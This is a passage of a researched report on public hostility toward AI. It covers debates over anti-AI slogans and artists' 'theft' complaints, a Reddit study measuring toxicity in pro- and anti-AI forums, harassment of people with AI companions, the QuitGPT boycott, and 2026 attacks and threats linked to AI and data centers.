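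The moral panic comparison doesn't fit all of the protesters either. In a moral panic, outrage far exceeds the actual harm, but Luccioni and LaCroix also call the underlying anxieties "genuine and justified" and describe strikes, copyright lawsuits and campaigns against data centers as responses to material problems. "Panic" is a poor word for people who object to the exhaust from gas turbines beside xAI's Colossus data center. It might better suit some fears of extinction if those fears are exaggerated, but Luccioni and LaCroix largely assume that they are without showing it.

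Nor is it clear that alarm benefits the companies overall, since some of the industry's own figures blame it for the public backlash.

The Reddit posts also give little support to the claim that hostile language hides human responsibility. People who complained about "AI slop" blamed Zuckerberg, advertisers and content creators. They also called AI's output shoddy, which is unlikely to make AI seem superhuman. This is only indirect evidence about "F*ck AI", a different expression, but it shows that people can condemn AI in general terms and still know which humans they are angry at.

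Broad hostility toward AI hasn't prevented narrow measures. Luccioni and LaCroix list temporary halts to data center construction in places from San Francisco to Thailand. The halts don't prove that any slogan helped, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that anger at AI mainly distracts people from data centers' use of land, water and electricity.

### The case for a broad slogan

The best reply to Luccioni and LaCroix is that a broad slogan can unite people whom a precise one would not. An illustrator, a call center worker and someone who lives beside a data center want different things and probably wouldn't protest for one another's causes. But they may have the same opponents, since a few large companies train models on artists' work, sell those models to employers and build data centers to run them. "AI" on a placard can refer well enough to that industry, even if it doesn't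 refer to a single technology.

Meadows defends writers' hostility to AI in *Against AI* and denies that their anger comes from "mindless groupthink" or from failing to understand the technology.

A broad campaign against AI could attract far more supporters than a narrow one. In a hypothetical town, 30 people object to a data center's water use, 25 others fear for their jobs and 20 more are angry about generated art. A campaign against AI attracts all 75, compared with 30 for a campaign about water. If the organizers of the broad campaign then demand a limit on water use, it still has more supporters than the narrow one unless at least 45 of the 75 (60%) drop out.

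But supporters might well drop out. Someone who hates generated art may welcome AI in medical research, as most Americans do, and companies can exploit that difference by answering every complaint with a promise of medical cures. Luccioni and LaCroix would rather people named the particular system. They point out that a large language model and a small, efficient program can both help to detect breast cancer, but their environmental impacts are very different. That is good advice for journalists and legislators, but such precise wording is hard to fit into a chant.

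An experiment could test part of the disagreement. Researchers could randomly assign people to read versions of a protest report that differ only in whether the crowd chants against AI, against a named company or for a specific rule. They would then ask readers how powerful and independent AI is, who is to blame for its harms, whether they would join the protest and which laws they would support. If Luccioni and LaCroix are right, the chant against AI should make AI seem more powerful and its makers less responsible. If the coalition argument is right, that chant should attract people with more varied grievances without reducing their support for specific laws.

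Both effects could occur, so their size would matter. Only evidence from real campaigns could show whether a coalition lasts. Researchers could compare similar towns, some where organizers used a broad slogan and others where they used a narrow one, and check how many supporters stayed once the campaign made a specific demand and whether it won that demand.

### "AI is theft"

Artists who call AI theft have a more specific complaint, that developers copied their work to train a system without asking or paying, then sold a product that competes with them. Protesters on ArtStation made this complaint in 2022. The title of *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists who refuse generative AI, expresses the same objection. Dislike of AI seems to be widespread among artists. Luccioni and LaCroix cite a 2026 study in which 99% of the visual artists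 polled disliked AI and 85% refused to use it, though artists who dislike AI may have been more likely to take part.

Some artists also object to losing credit. Michael Jones carves animals out of wood with a chainsaw. AI-generated images began to circulate online showing sculptures like his alongside other people who claimed to have made them.

US copyright law covers only part of this. It protects particular works but not an artist's general style, and it allows some copying without permission as "fair use". Courts consider, among other things, whether the copying harms the market for the original. Luccioni and LaCroix note that some scholars think generative AI may fail that test because it directly affects the value of artists' work. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to the largest known copyright settlement, but this doesn't establish that training on lawfully obtained work is illegal, because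 a settlement isn't a ruling and the case was about pirated copies of books. Lawsuits against OpenAI, Microsoft and others continue.

People who say "AI is theft" are objecting to more than copyright infringement. They hold that training on someone's work without consent is wrong even if a court calls it fair use, and many would add that imitating an artist's style takes something that belongs to the artist. "Theft" is a loose word for this, because an illustrator still has her picture after a company copies it, though she may lose future commissions and control over the picture. A court victory for the developers would not resolve that complaint. Training only on licensed work would address the objection about consent, but not the fear of being replaced.

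Hostility to AI can also hurt the artists it is meant to protect. Luccioni and LaCroix describe employers who press artists to use AI while audiences and colleagues shun those who do. Writers have lost book deals, places in literary prizes and jobs because people suspected them of using it. The suspicion has fallen disproportionately on Black and other nonwhite authors, and on newcomers who haven't yet developed a recognizable style. AI detectors offer the accused little protection, since early studies found them biased against non-native English speakers.

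## Measurements of online communities: whom hostile posts attack

In the largest online forums devoted to the dispute over AI, rude posts attack people on the other side more often than they attack AI. Supporters of AI are no politer than its opponents. Most of the evidence comes from *Anti-AI in the Wild*, a 2026 study of 25 Reddit forums by Yage Zhang and five colleagues. Smaller studies describe harassment of people who have AI companions.

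### How the researchers measured toxicity

The researchers chose 21 polarized AI communities, which are forums that exist to support, oppose or argue about AI. Fifteen oppose it, including r/antiai and r/ArtistHate. Four support it, including r/DefendingAIArt, and two host arguments between the sides. For comparison, the researchers added four large forums for general discussion of AI, such as r/ChatGPT.

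The researchers collected 931,640 posts from the release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, to June 15, 2026. They took every post because a trial search for terms such as "clanker" and "AI slop" found only about 30% of a sample from the polarized forums. People there often make their point with a picture or leave it implied by the forum's name. The researchers then discarded deleted posts and those with fewer than five words of text below the title, which left 335,647 posts, including 64,776 from polarized forums.

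Next they wrote rules for deciding whether a post is toxic and which one target it mainly attacks. The rules count harsh criticism of AI as toxic only if it becomes rude or insulting. Complaining that ChatGPT fails at elementary arithmetic is acceptable, but calling an AI-generated clip "revolting garbage" is toxic. Three of the researchers separately labeled 766 posts, then discussed and settled their disagreements. Before discussion, their agreement on which polarized posts were toxic was 0.69, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so even trained readers often differed about what counts as rude.

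The researchers then tested eight language models against the human labels. Labels from GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, matched the human ones most closely, so they used it to label the rest of the posts. They gave it only the title and text of each post, without the forum's name, the pictures or the comments.

### How many posts are toxic

| Forums | Posts analyzed | Toxic | Main target of toxic posts |
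|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-AI (4) | 14,433 | 35.6% | Opponents of AI (67.2%) |
| Anti-AI (15) | 41,447 | 29.1% | Supporters of AI (46.5%) |
| Mixed (2) | 8,896 | 24.7% | Both sides, about equally (39.0% and 41.2%) |
| All polarized (21) | 64,776 | 30.0% | People more than AI |
| General (4) | 270,869 | 4.4% | AI systems and companies (67.5%) |

Toxic posts are almost seven times as common in polarized forums as in general ones. The difference remains when each forum counts equally, whatever its size (26.3% versus 4.4%).

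The 35.6% toxicity rate for pro-AI forums mostly reflects r/DefendingAIArt, which supplied 94.3% of the pro-AI posts and had a rate of 37.2%. The rate in the other three was 9.8%. When each forum counts equally, the order reverses, with pro-AI forums averaging 25.3% and anti-AI forums 27.5%. Rates differ far more between individual forums than between the two sides, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the pro-AI, anti-AI and mixed forums.

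The gap between the polarized and general forums does not show that arguing about AI makes people seven times as rude, because the forums differ in topic, size, age and moderation. Moderation could affect the comparison because the researchers could not analyze deleted posts. They discarded 31% of the general forums' posts because the text or the author's name was marked as removed or deleted, compared with 8% in the polarized forums. If moderators had deleted many insults, the general forums would look more civil than they were. But about 60% of those missing posts would have to have been toxic to bring the general forums' share of toxic posts up to 30%, and many were probably spam or posts that their authors withdrew. Moderation is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

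The 30% figure is also weak evidence about the public, because people often join these forums when they are already angry. Even in these forums, most posts are not toxic.

### Correcting for the model's mistakes

On the 766 human-labeled posts, GPT-5.4-mini identified 79% of the toxic posts (a recall of 0.79), and 73% of the posts it labeled toxic were toxic (a precision of 0.73).

These figures allow a rough correction of the measured 30%. Out of 1,000 posts from polarized forums, the model would label 300 toxic. At a precision of 0.73, 219 of those labels would be correct. If those 219 posts are 79% of all the toxic posts, there are about 277 in total (219 ÷ 0.79), so the corrected rate is about 27.7%.

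That correction is rough because it pools figures from two very different samples, 382 posts from polarized forums and 384 from general ones. Precision depends on how common toxic posts are. When they are rare, a few false alarms can outnumber the correct detections, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows for content moderation generally. The model was wrong about seven of the 12 posts it flagged in the general sample and 25 of the 108 it flagged in the polarized sample. The pooled precision is therefore too low for polarized forums and much too high for general ones.

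A better method, the Rogan–Gladen correction, relies on two rates that do not depend on how common toxic posts are. Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of non-toxic posts that the model correctly leaves alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula for labels made by language models:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

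In the polarized sample, the model flagged 83 of the 105 toxic posts (a sensitivity of 0.79) and did not flag 252 of the other 277 (a specificity of 0.91). With these values, the formula leaves the measured rate of 30% almost unchanged, because the false alarms and the misses nearly cancel out. The same calculation lowers the rate in general forums from 4.4% to about 3.7%.

Zhang and colleagues apply this correction to the gap between the two groups, measured as a ratio of odds. The odds of a toxic post are the number of toxic posts divided by the number of others, so 30 toxic posts among 100 give odds of 30 to 70. Before correction, the odds were 9.2 times as high in polarized forums as in general ones. The ratio rose to 11.1 after correction, and to 20.4 when the researchers used only the human labels. These two ratios are very uncertain because the human readers found only seven toxic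 posts in the general sample. But both are larger than the uncorrected ratio, so the model's mistakes did not create the gap.

Results for individual forums are less reliable. The model often missed sarcasm and contempt for AI-generated content, especially when the writer used the word "slop," so a forum full of sarcastic remarks about slop could have a toxicity score that is too low. The model also sometimes flagged people who swore at an AI product without insulting anyone, and three of its 32 false alarms were posts by people reporting harassment.

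### People and machines as targets

Multiplying the rates by the target shares shows how often each side attacks the other. Almost one in four posts in pro-AI forums is a toxic attack on AI's opponents (67.2% of 35.6%). In anti-AI forums, about one in seven is a toxic attack on AI's supporters. In examples the researchers paraphrased to protect the writers' privacy, a supporter calls critics of AI images "clueless fools" and an opponent calls AI enthusiasts "disgusting ableists".

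The model rarely mixed up the two sides, reversing the direction of the attack in only five of the 88 posts that both it and the human readers labeled toxic. It was less reliable on posts that attacked several targets or an institution such as a school.

Toxic posts in smaller anti-AI forums often have different targets from those in the large ones. In r/clankers, 84.1% of toxic posts attack AI systems. One reason is that people go there to mock robots and chatbots, while r/ArtistHate is largely about a dispute between artists and people who generate images. Another is that the codebook counts insults to robots and to AI-generated content as attacks on AI systems, so it assigns the same target to a joke about a clumsy delivery robot and a furious post about a chatbot.

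Three large forums (r/antiai, r/ArtistHate and r/Ai_art_is_not_art) dominate the totals, supplying 77% of the anti-AI posts. In each of them, between 46% and 60% of toxic posts attack AI's supporters. If each forum counts equally, the tendency to target supporters more often than AI systems and companies nearly disappears. It holds in only seven of the 13 anti-AI forums with at least 20 toxic posts. Most toxic posts against people come from a few big forums, and r/clankers has few such posts.

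General forums have a low rate of toxic posts, but they are so large that they produced about 12,000 of the 31,400 in the study. Two-thirds of those 12,000 posts attack AI systems and companies. There is a lot of anger at AI itself among people who use chatbots and come to these forums to complain about them.

### More posts, but not ruder ones

Monthly posts in the polarized forums, counted after cleaning, grew from 124 in January 2023 to 4,712 in January 2026. The share that were toxic rose from 24.3% in 2023 to 30.3% in 2024, and from then on stayed between 26.7% and 35.2% every month. At these rates, toxic posts grew from around 30 to around 1,400 a month, and nearly all of the increase came from the growth in posting.

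Big events had the same effect. Posts in polarized forums rose by 141% in March 2025, during the craze for Ghibli-style pictures, but the toxicity rate stayed between 28.4% and 32.1% from February to April. The 141% figure probably overstates the effect of the pictures, because r/antiai, which became the largest anti-AI forum in the study, opened that month. The release of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 coincided with a 51% rise in posts.

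There is no clear evidence that new insults made these forums ruder. The rate rose in 2024, when "slop" was becoming popular, but there were few posts from 2023 to compare with, and the mix of forums was changing. There was no lasting increase after "clanker" became popular in the summer of 2025. People who were already angry may have just changed their vocabulary. The figures do not measure whether the insults led anyone to join a forum.

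### Pictures, comments and other sites

Almost half of the posts the researchers collected from polarized forums had no text below the title. Many people there post only a meme, a screenshot or a generated picture. In r/FuckAI, only 516 of 5,444 posts remained after cleaning. The toxicity rates therefore describe people who write out their opinions, who may be calmer or angrier than people who post memes.

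The toxicity figures also exclude comments, so they miss insults made in reply to polite posts and hostile replies by users whose own posts are civil. Personal attacks are probably more common in comments, where users are responding to someone, but the study did not measure this.

Reddit's structure could affect the results. Its users sort themselves into forums with their own moderators, so supporters and opponents of AI can mostly avoid each other. Artists and AI users meet under different rules on X and Discord, and Zhang and colleagues suggest studying those sites in future work.

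*Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits* (2024) found that people quickly accuse posters of using AI, especially in forums that ban AI art. The more attention a picture receives, the more likely someone is to make the accusation, so a successful human artist may face more suspicion than an unnoticed AI user. These accusations are not necessarily toxic, and some come from people enforcing a forum's rules, but they can be unpleasant for an artist who drew the picture by hand.

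### From insults to action

The researchers also searched all 931,640 posts for discussion of action against AI, using the names of known tools and general terms such as "boycott". The language model then picked out 3,312 posts that discussed a specific action. These included posts that only asked a question about a tool, so they show what people were discussing but not how many took part.

Polarized and general forums discussed different kinds of action. In polarized forums, 56% of action posts concerned protecting or disrupting the data used to train AI. Most of these, 34% of all action posts there, were about image cloaking, which artists use to protect their pictures from AI training. In general forums, 57% of action posts were about detecting AI-written text. Many of these concerned schoolwork, so some may have come from students who feared a false accusation and did not necessarily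 oppose AI. Data poisoning, the deliberate spoiling of training data, accounted for less than 5% of action posts across all 25 forums.

These shares overrepresent actions that involve a named tool. After checking 2,000 posts that the search had skipped, the researchers estimated that the search had found nearly all posts about image cloaking but only 9% of those about opting out of AI training.

In forums where a larger share of toxic posts attacks AI's supporters, a larger share of the posts about action concerns image cloaking and other tools aimed at training data. The records of individual authors do not support the inference that people start by insulting AI users and go on to use these tools.

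Authors who posted about an action had about 31% lower odds of having also posted something toxic than other authors who posted as much and mainly used the same forum. Before adjustment, their odds were three times as high as other authors'. Of the 2,464 authors who posted about an action, 27.4% had also posted something toxic, compared with 11.4% of all 175,246 authors. But people who post often have more opportunities to do both. After the researchers accounted for how much each person posted, the odds ratio fell to 1.41. It fell to 0.69 after they also accounted for the forum each person mainly used.

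The order of posts supports the same conclusion. Among the 676 authors who had posted both kinds, toxic posts came first about as often as they would by chance. The odds are probably lower because many posts about actions exchange practical information. Someone asking how to protect a portfolio, for example, has little reason to insult the people who might answer.

Some AI supporters tolerate artists' efforts to protect their pictures. The researchers read 14 posts on pro-AI forums that criticized image cloaking. Five mocked the people who used it and six doubted that it worked, but none denied that artists had a right to protect their work.

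### Reporting, voting and bans

Opponents and supporters of AI both try to use Reddit's rules and tools against each other. In 2023, the moderators of one anti-AI forum said they were banning AI supporters by hand because the bots that normally did it were down. Three years later, someone in a pro-AI forum asked why the forum didn't have a bot to ban members of anti-AI forums.

Such bans punish people for belonging to a group, whatever they have posted. Moderators can defend the bans as a way to keep out people who come only to pick fights. But the bans also exclude curious visitors, and may partly explain why the two sides seldom talk to each other even though they often talk about each other.

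Zhang and colleagues read all 25 posts that a model had classed as harassment or pressure in pro-AI and anti-AI forums. Five of the 12 posts from pro-AI forums proposed a specific step, such as reporting opponents to Reddit's administrators or voting in a coordinated way. Five of the 13 from anti-AI forums described one, such as reporting AI-generated images as spam or using automated copyright checks against AI-generated videos.

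Harassment and pressure made up 7.5% of the action posts in pro-AI forums and 1.1% in anti-AI forums, but most of these posts did not propose either. Seven of the 12 pro-AI posts were complaints about harassment by opponents of AI, including a collection of attacks on an independent game developer. Eight of the 13 anti-AI posts only expressed anger or commented on the other side. That leaves five proposals from each side, too few to say which one does this more. The search was also poor at finding actions that involve no named tool, and people who plan harassment may prefer to do it in private.

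### Harassment of people with AI companions

People who use chatbots for friendship or romance face more personal hostility. One of the 15 anti-AI forums in the Reddit study, r/cogsuckers, is named after an insult for them.

The most serious account comes from *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (Eom, Renner and Chinn, 2026), an interview study of 20 long-term users of AI companions. One user posted a screenshot of a conversation with a companion and deleted it within two hours because people responded by calling the user psychotic and sending threats of death, rape and doxxing (publishing someone's private details). The same user said that a woman in a related chat group had been doxxed and had received harassing letters in the mail.

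This evidence is one person's experience and a secondhand report, and interviews with 20 volunteers from Reddit cannot show how common such threats are. Milder hostility came up more often in the interviews. One therapist's own support group called them "double-crazy", and other interviewees resented the assumption that they could not get along with people or needed rescuing.

The largest forum for these relationships, r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, has also attracted abuse. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 1,506 of its most popular posts. One member had received a message asking if they were "mentally insane" for wanting to marry a robot, and responded by making a celebratory picture about it. Another told the harassers that people were leaving the group and that bullying isolated people would not make them less isolated.

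Some people may well have left, but the forum kept growing. It had more than 27,000 members at the time of that study and more than 75,000 at the time of a later one, *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026). Some of the newcomers may have joined only to watch. Hostility also brought in a few sympathetic members, including one who discovered the forum through a hateful post on r/ChatGPT and was relieved to find "people like me".

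Lee and colleagues combined 41,867 posts and comments from the forum with 43 survey responses and 13 interviews. Interviewees tended to prefer private or invitation-only groups because they expected more harassment and trolling in public. If the people who have suffered most withdraw to such groups, studies of public forums will underestimate the abuse. When forum members discussed outsiders, their language was more negative than usual but also more energetic and assertive.

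Besides harassment, participants faced changes by AI companies, which they found more disruptive to their relationships with AI companions than public opinion or the views of friends and family. When OpenAI replaced the model behind many companions in August 2025, the forum's mood began a long decline.

Mockery can also affect people who were not attacked directly. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a young adult with an AI partner described feeling ashamed after watching videos that mocked people like them. The comments, which said that such people use AI because no one loves them, made the shame worse. Another participant thought the worst part of the relationship was being unable to tell anyone. *Can’t help falling in love… with a bot?* reports that YouTube commenters call users of AI companions delusional or creepy, and treats these labels as a way of deciding whose love counts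 as legitimate.

Interviewees in *'My Dataset of Love'* (2025), however, described no social stigma and shared their relationships enthusiastically on social media. People who are happy to publicize an AI partner may have met the least hostility or care least about it. Coppolillo and Ferrara (2026), in *Gendered Pathways in AI Companionship*, traced the posting histories of about 3,000 active members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, most of whom appeared to be women. Toxicity was generally low in the other forums these members used, but higher in a few devoted to AI pornography or gender. That makes constant abuse in those forums unlikely, but the study did not measure private messages or count attacks on the members themselves.

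It is also unclear how much of the hostility is about AI. The hateful post on r/ChatGPT appeared in a forum full of chatbot users, and someone can be enthusiastic about AI at work but find an AI husband ridiculous. One interviewee in Eom and colleagues' study thought the real cause was discomfort with neurodivergent women expressing their sexuality in public. Another blamed a belief that AI is evil or controlled by people with bad intentions. In other cases the objection is plainly to AI. One participant in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* had many artist friends who strongly opposed the technology, and he told them he did not use it at all.

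## Event records: protests, boycotts and violence

Far fewer people have marched against AI companies than have complained about AI online, and very few have attacked anyone over it. A boycott of ChatGPT drew the most participants, by its organizers' count, but it protested a military contract. Two attacks in the United States in April 2026 started an argument about whether alarming or hostile talk about AI leads to violence. One suspect had clearly absorbed such talk, but that doesn't prove it made him violent. In the other case, police had not named a suspect a week later.

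### Street protests

On September 18, 2026, protesters marched outside the San Francisco offices of OpenAI and Anthropic to demand an emergency response to the AI race. They warned of rogue agents and human extinction. Eastman, who was hostile to the marchers, called the group small, which could mean a dozen people or a few hundred.

Either number is tiny compared with the 27% of voters in Jain's poll who thought AI would probably cause human extinction, but turnout is a poor measure of opinion. Few people march about any issue, and most of those voters live far from San Francisco.

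Other protesters have had more local aims. The Soufan Center, which studies security and extremism, reports in *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) that residents held Malaysia's first protest at a data center construction site in February 2026, citing environmental and health concerns. It adds that opponents of data centers in Aragon, Spain, mostly blame elected officials, not the American companies building there.

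### The QuitGPT boycott

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would let the US Department of Defense use its models on classified networks. Anthropic had refused a similar arrangement. A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to stop using ChatGPT, citing fears of autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

OECD's *Public Boycott of OpenAI After Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) puts the campaign's claimed support at 1.5 million people. That claim grew to more than 2.5 million, a figure that covers people who canceled a subscription, pledged to stop using the app or shared news of the boycott on social media, according to FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. People who shared a post may have kept using ChatGPT. Even if all 2.5 million had left, they would have been less than 0.3% of its 900 million weekly users.

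The best independent figures come from Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app use. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) reports that daily US removals of the ChatGPT app nearly quadrupled, rising 295% from Friday, February 27 to Saturday, February 28. This isn't the share of users lost, and some people who removed the app may have reinstalled it later or switched to the website. New US downloads fell 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, or about 17% over the two days.

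Many people seem to have moved to another chatbot. US downloads of Anthropic's Claude rose 37% on February 27 and 51% the next day, when it became the most popular iPhone app, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A person who replaces ChatGPT with Claude is rejecting OpenAI or its contract, so the boycott is weak evidence of hostility to AI itself.

OpenAI kept the Pentagon contract but promised to change it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "we shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday" and said the amended version would prohibit using the systems for domestic surveillance of US citizens (eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*). The timing suggests public anger contributed, though Altman may also have been responding to employees or officials. The promise did not address the boycotters' other main fear, autonomous weapons.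 ArtStation's "NoAI" tag of 2022 was also a partial concession.

### Vandalism and sabotage

Activists have interfered with Waymo's driverless taxis since the service began in San Francisco. In "coning," the best-known form of protest, they immobilize a car with traffic cones. The Soufan Center describes such acts as sporadic and largely symbolic, and does not count them. The motive is often unclear, because someone who stops a driverless taxi may be angry about AI or only about traffic.

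Attacks on Tesla raise the same problem. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath in England, wrote *'Welcome Spring, Burn a Tesla'* (2025) during a wave of these attacks. It distinguishes reactions to Elon Musk's role in the Trump administration from an anarchist campaign against technology. Neither was mainly about AI, so counting every damaged Tesla as an attack on AI would greatly exaggerate hostility toward it.

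Anarchist groups in Europe appear to have done much more physical damage than American opponents of AI. *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) describes several recent attacks for which such groups claimed responsibility.

| Date | Place | Damage or target | Stated motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Meudon, France | Arson at the construction site of an AI data center | The operator's alleged role in surveillance and the war in Gaza |
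| January 2026 | Berlin | Power cut to 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses | Opposition to fossil fuels and to the power demand of AI data centers |
| April 2026 | Pisa, Italy | Construction site of a university technology center | Links between technology, research and war |
| April 2026 | Near Bourges, France | Electrical facilities supplying arms factories | Links between technology, research and war |

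AI was at most one grievance among several in these cases. The Vulkangruppe, the network behind the Berlin attack, has been active since 2011, so recent hostility to AI can't have created the group, though it may have influenced its choice of targets.

In a milder action in July 2026, members of the environmental group Extinction Rebellion in the Netherlands threw balloons of chemicals at a Microsoft data center. They cited its electricity use and the undemocratic power of a few very rich people, according to The Soufan Center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026).

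### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on April 10, 2026, a man threw a firebomb at Altman's home in San Francisco. It started a small fire at a gate but injured no one. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters later that morning. Prosecutors allege that he had traveled to California to kill Altman and that he threatened to burn down the headquarters and kill anyone inside (U.S. Department of Justice, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026).

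The evidence for the alleged motive comes mainly from a document that police found on him. Prosecutors say it called for killing AI executives and investors, admitted the attempt on Altman and asked others to join in. It also warned of humanity's "impending extinction," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026).

Moreno-Gama, who also faces federal charges, pleaded not guilty on May 5 to state charges including attempted murder and attempted arson. His public defender, Diamond Ward, attributed his actions to "a mental health crisis and not any desire to harm," and the judge ordered an evaluation (AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*). Ward had earlier called the case "a property crime at best," according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis,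 Defense Says* (2026). His parents said he had never harmed anyone and had recently begun having mental health problems.

Barr (2026) reports in *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail* that gunfire also struck Altman's home within days of the firebombing. The shooting can't count as an attack on AI without a known motive.

### Attacks and threats against local officials

Shots were fired at the home of Indianapolis councilman Ron Gibson on April 6, four days before the attack on Altman. Gibson had backed a plan that month for a data center in his district. A note reading "No Data Centers" points to a motive, but a week later police had not confirmed one or shared details of a suspect.

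In May, the treasurer of Saline Township, Michigan, where a disputed data center was under construction, announced her resignation, citing death threats. In June, the authorities disrupted an alleged plot to kill senior officials at a martial arts event at the White House. The Soufan Center reports that the plotters had a range of grievances, including the water that data centers use. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) reports that by September, officials in several communities faced threats and police were arresting residents at public meetings. An arrest at a meeting does not necessarily indicate violence, since police can also remove people for disrupting it.

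Threats over AI are a very small share of the threats local officials receive. The Bridging Divides Initiative, a Princeton group that tracks political violence, found at least six cases of threats or harassment over AI policy or data centers in the year to April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. The group's *Threats and Harassment Dataset* (2025) contains about 350 incidents on all subjects from the first eight months of 2025. At that rate, there would be about 525 incidents in a year, and six is just over 1% of that. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and many threats go unreported.

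The Soufan Center also searched X and Reddit for threats related to data centers between July 2025 and July 2026. It found hundreds of posts with threatening language, a small fraction of the posts opposing data centers. Most of the direct threats concerned infrastructure, and many others were too vague to be credible. Clara Broekaert, an analyst at the center, said that threats increasingly name the officials who approve projects, according to the Miami Herald.

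### What extremism researchers say

Anti-technology extremists regard technology as a single system that threatens humanity, and they want to eradicate it. Lubrano (2026), in *A Silent Escalation*, explains that AI has become a major target because it symbolizes that system and raises many fears, from unemployment to extinction. Most critics of AI don't want to eradicate technology. For instance, a resident who wants a data center built elsewhere may have no objection to the internet.

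In GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), the researcher Jordyn Abrams also distinguishes extremists who mainly want to destroy technology, or one type of it such as AI, from those in existing movements who add complaints about technology to a different cause. Both groups spread their ideas on social media, which Abrams thinks could draw in people with ordinary grievances. In an extreme case, Italian police arrested a 26-year-old in Rome on April 3, 2026, for allegedly preparing terrorist acts inspired by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber," who killed three people in a campaign against technology. Lubrano reports that the suspect ran an Instagram account with more than 200,000 followers. Very few of those followers can have turned violent, or there would be far more attacks.

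In *Beyond Misuse*, a 2026 article in *CTC Sentinel*, Yannick Veilleux-Lepage argues that AI is creating social conditions that have led to political violence in the past. One is an "accountability gap." When an AI system contributes to a harmful decision, it may be hard to say which person was responsible, so people direct their anger at a visible executive or building. He also expects attackers to turn to local officials as executives improve their security. The shooting in Indianapolis fits the accountability gap better than the shift to local officials. It happened before the attack on Altman, so it can't have been a response to any precautions taken after that attack, although some companies may have tightened security after the killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive in December 2024.

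Some researchers partly blame AI's enthusiasts for anti-tech extremism. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) reports their view that talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people feel desperate. People who believe that AI will take their jobs whatever they do may see voting and petitioning as pointless, and a few may consider violence instead.

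This is plausible, but the same belief could just as easily make people give up. It also doesn't fit the Altman case well, because a person who asks others to join a campaign against AI companies presumably thinks AI can still be stopped. Local opponents of data centers have even less reason to despair, because they often block or delay projects.

Lubrano sees a steady escalation in anti-technology violence but acknowledges that nobody has a comprehensive database of attacks. Existing records often classify them under other causes, such as environmentalism. A list of recent incidents can't establish a trend without an equally thorough list for earlier years. Lubrano attributes most attacks to small cells and people acting alone, and rejects the idea of a coordinated international campaign. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* warns that the two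 American attacks in April don't show that a unified movement exists.

### Whether rhetoric caused the violence

Moreno-Gama had encountered warnings about AI. He had joined a group that wants to pause AI development and often posted on its Discord server. According to The Soufan Center, his online activity progressed from interest in AI safety to fear of extinction and finally to endorsing martyrdom. Months before the attack, he reportedly suggested in a podcast interview "Luigi'ing" technology executives, a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing UnitedHealthcare's chief executive.

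This record shows what he read and wrote, but not what he would have done otherwise. He may have joined the group because he was already afraid. His lawyer blames a mental health crisis, and Mangione's example may have led him to consider violence when the warnings alone would not have. All of these could have contributed. No court has yet decided what he intended.

The document describes AI as a danger to human survival, an argument that does not depend on contempt for AI or its users. Altman himself has said that AI could lead to mass destruction. Even if such warnings influenced Moreno-Gama, that would not show that insults like "clanker" or "slop" make people violent. The note in Indianapolis was about a different grievance, data centers.

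Surveys offer broader but weaker evidence. Abrams cites a study that found "a robust association between technological fear and support for political violence" among American adults. People who distrust institutions may be more likely both to fear technology and to support violence, in which case reducing their fear of AI might do little to reduce that support. Also, many people who tell a pollster that violence is justified would never commit any.

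Researchers also disagree about whether Americans are becoming more tolerant of political violence. Robert Pape, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, has tracked a growing number who tolerate it against officials or corporations, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. But a preprint listed in UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention's *Political Violence* reports that support fell in mid-2026. Opinion of AI was poor at the time, so fear of AI probably wasn't having a large effect on support for violence nationally. It could still have affected a few people, any one of whom could carry out an attack.

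Attacks are so rare that even a large effect of alarming claims about AI would be hard to detect. Suppose that 50 million Americans hear such claims, and that without them they would commit an average of one attack a year. Even if the claims had no effect, two or more attacks would occur by chance in about a quarter of years. A year with two attacks therefore couldn't show whether the claims had doubled the risk or had no effect.

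### How protest groups and the industry responded

The group that Moreno-Gama had joined distanced itself from the attack and from violence, as did many other organizations worried about AI. Agustín Covarrubias, co-director of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on the risks of advanced AI, called the attacks on Altman's home "horrifying." He thought it wrong to blame people who work on AI safety, but accepted that some people might misinterpret arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme action, so he said preventing radicalization had to be "an active, ongoing effort."

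Messages supporting the attacker also appeared online, though far fewer than after the UnitedHealthcare killing. Lubrano quotes one person who wrote that "this should be a nightly occurrence."

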